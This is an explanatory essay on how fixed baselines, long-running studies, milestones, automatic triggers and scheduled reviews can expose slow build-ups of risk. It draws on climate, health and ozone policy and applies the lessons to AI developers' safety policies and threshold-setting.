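A fixed baseline makes the total of many small increases visible. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 measures progress against 1990 emissions and limits total emissions over each five-year period, so high emissions in one year still count against the limit in later years of that period. An independent committee reports on progress every year. Britain met its first three five-year limits, and by 2024 its emissions were less than half their 1990 level. The Act was not the only cause, because emissions were already falling before 2008 and some factories moved abroad.

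Anthropic already uses a fixed baseline for one danger. To judge whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, it suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's release in 2026 does not change the baseline.

A fixed baseline is harder to keep for AI capabilities than for human skills, because benchmarks go out of date quickly. Evaluators can link old tests to new ones, as Ho and colleagues did, but Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. To track human skills, a hospital can have its doctors work without AI for a week each year and compare the results for decades.

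Long studies can find slow-acting causes that no single examination would reveal. In 1948, researchers began following 5,209 adults in Framingham, Massachusetts, and examined them every two years. The study helped establish that high blood pressure and cholesterol raise the risk of heart disease, but the researchers needed more than a decade to gather enough evidence. A similar study of people's reliance on AI that began in 2027 might produce its first firm results around 2040. The expense of starting early is small compared with the harm of lacking the data, but governments would need quicker indicators in the meantime.

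A visible milestone can make a gradual change easier to act on. For example, people reacted more strongly to a record of frozen and unfrozen lakes than to a temperature graph. METR's November figure had a similar effect on a small scale. Anthropic's progress had been speeding up for about a year, but it became national news on the day METR published its estimate, when Scripps News covered it in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

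Milestones are more effective if they trigger a response agreed in advance. Switzerland's tax on the carbon in heating fuels rises automatically when emissions miss a target. The tax rose from 12 francs a tonne in 2008 to 120 in 2022, and the last increase took effect even though voters had rejected a new climate law the year before. The United States had less success with a rule that cut doctors' fees under Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people, whenever spending grew too fast. Congress repeatedly blocked the cuts from 2003 and abolished the rule in 2015. An automatic trigger is more likely to survive if each step is small and the people it affects can't easily overturn it.

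The same lesson applies to company policies. If crossing a threshold brings very burdensome obligations, the company has a strong reason to decide that it hasn't crossed it. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

Random variation also affects where to set a trigger. Suppose doctors working without AI find growths in 28% of patients, and a regulator promises to act if that rate falls below 25%. With 800 examinations, the measured rate could easily be off by three percentage points by chance, so the regulator would often get false alarms. With 8,000 examinations, the margin shrinks to about one point.

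Scheduled reviews help if the reviewers can tighten the rules. The 1987 agreement on ozone-destroying gases required governments to reassess the science at least every four years. Its first version would only have halved CFC production, but by 1992 governments had agreed to end it in rich countries by 1996. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which is often enough for a fast-moving field. But Williams and Freund point out that the company largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that its policy requires an outside review only in limited circumstances.

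Frequent changes to a developer's policy can hide a build-up of risk if the standard changes along with the results. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes were probably improvements, because a threshold written before anyone has seen a capability may measure the wrong thing. If a developer reported its next few results against both the old threshold and the new one, readers could tell whether the risk itself had changed or only the standard.
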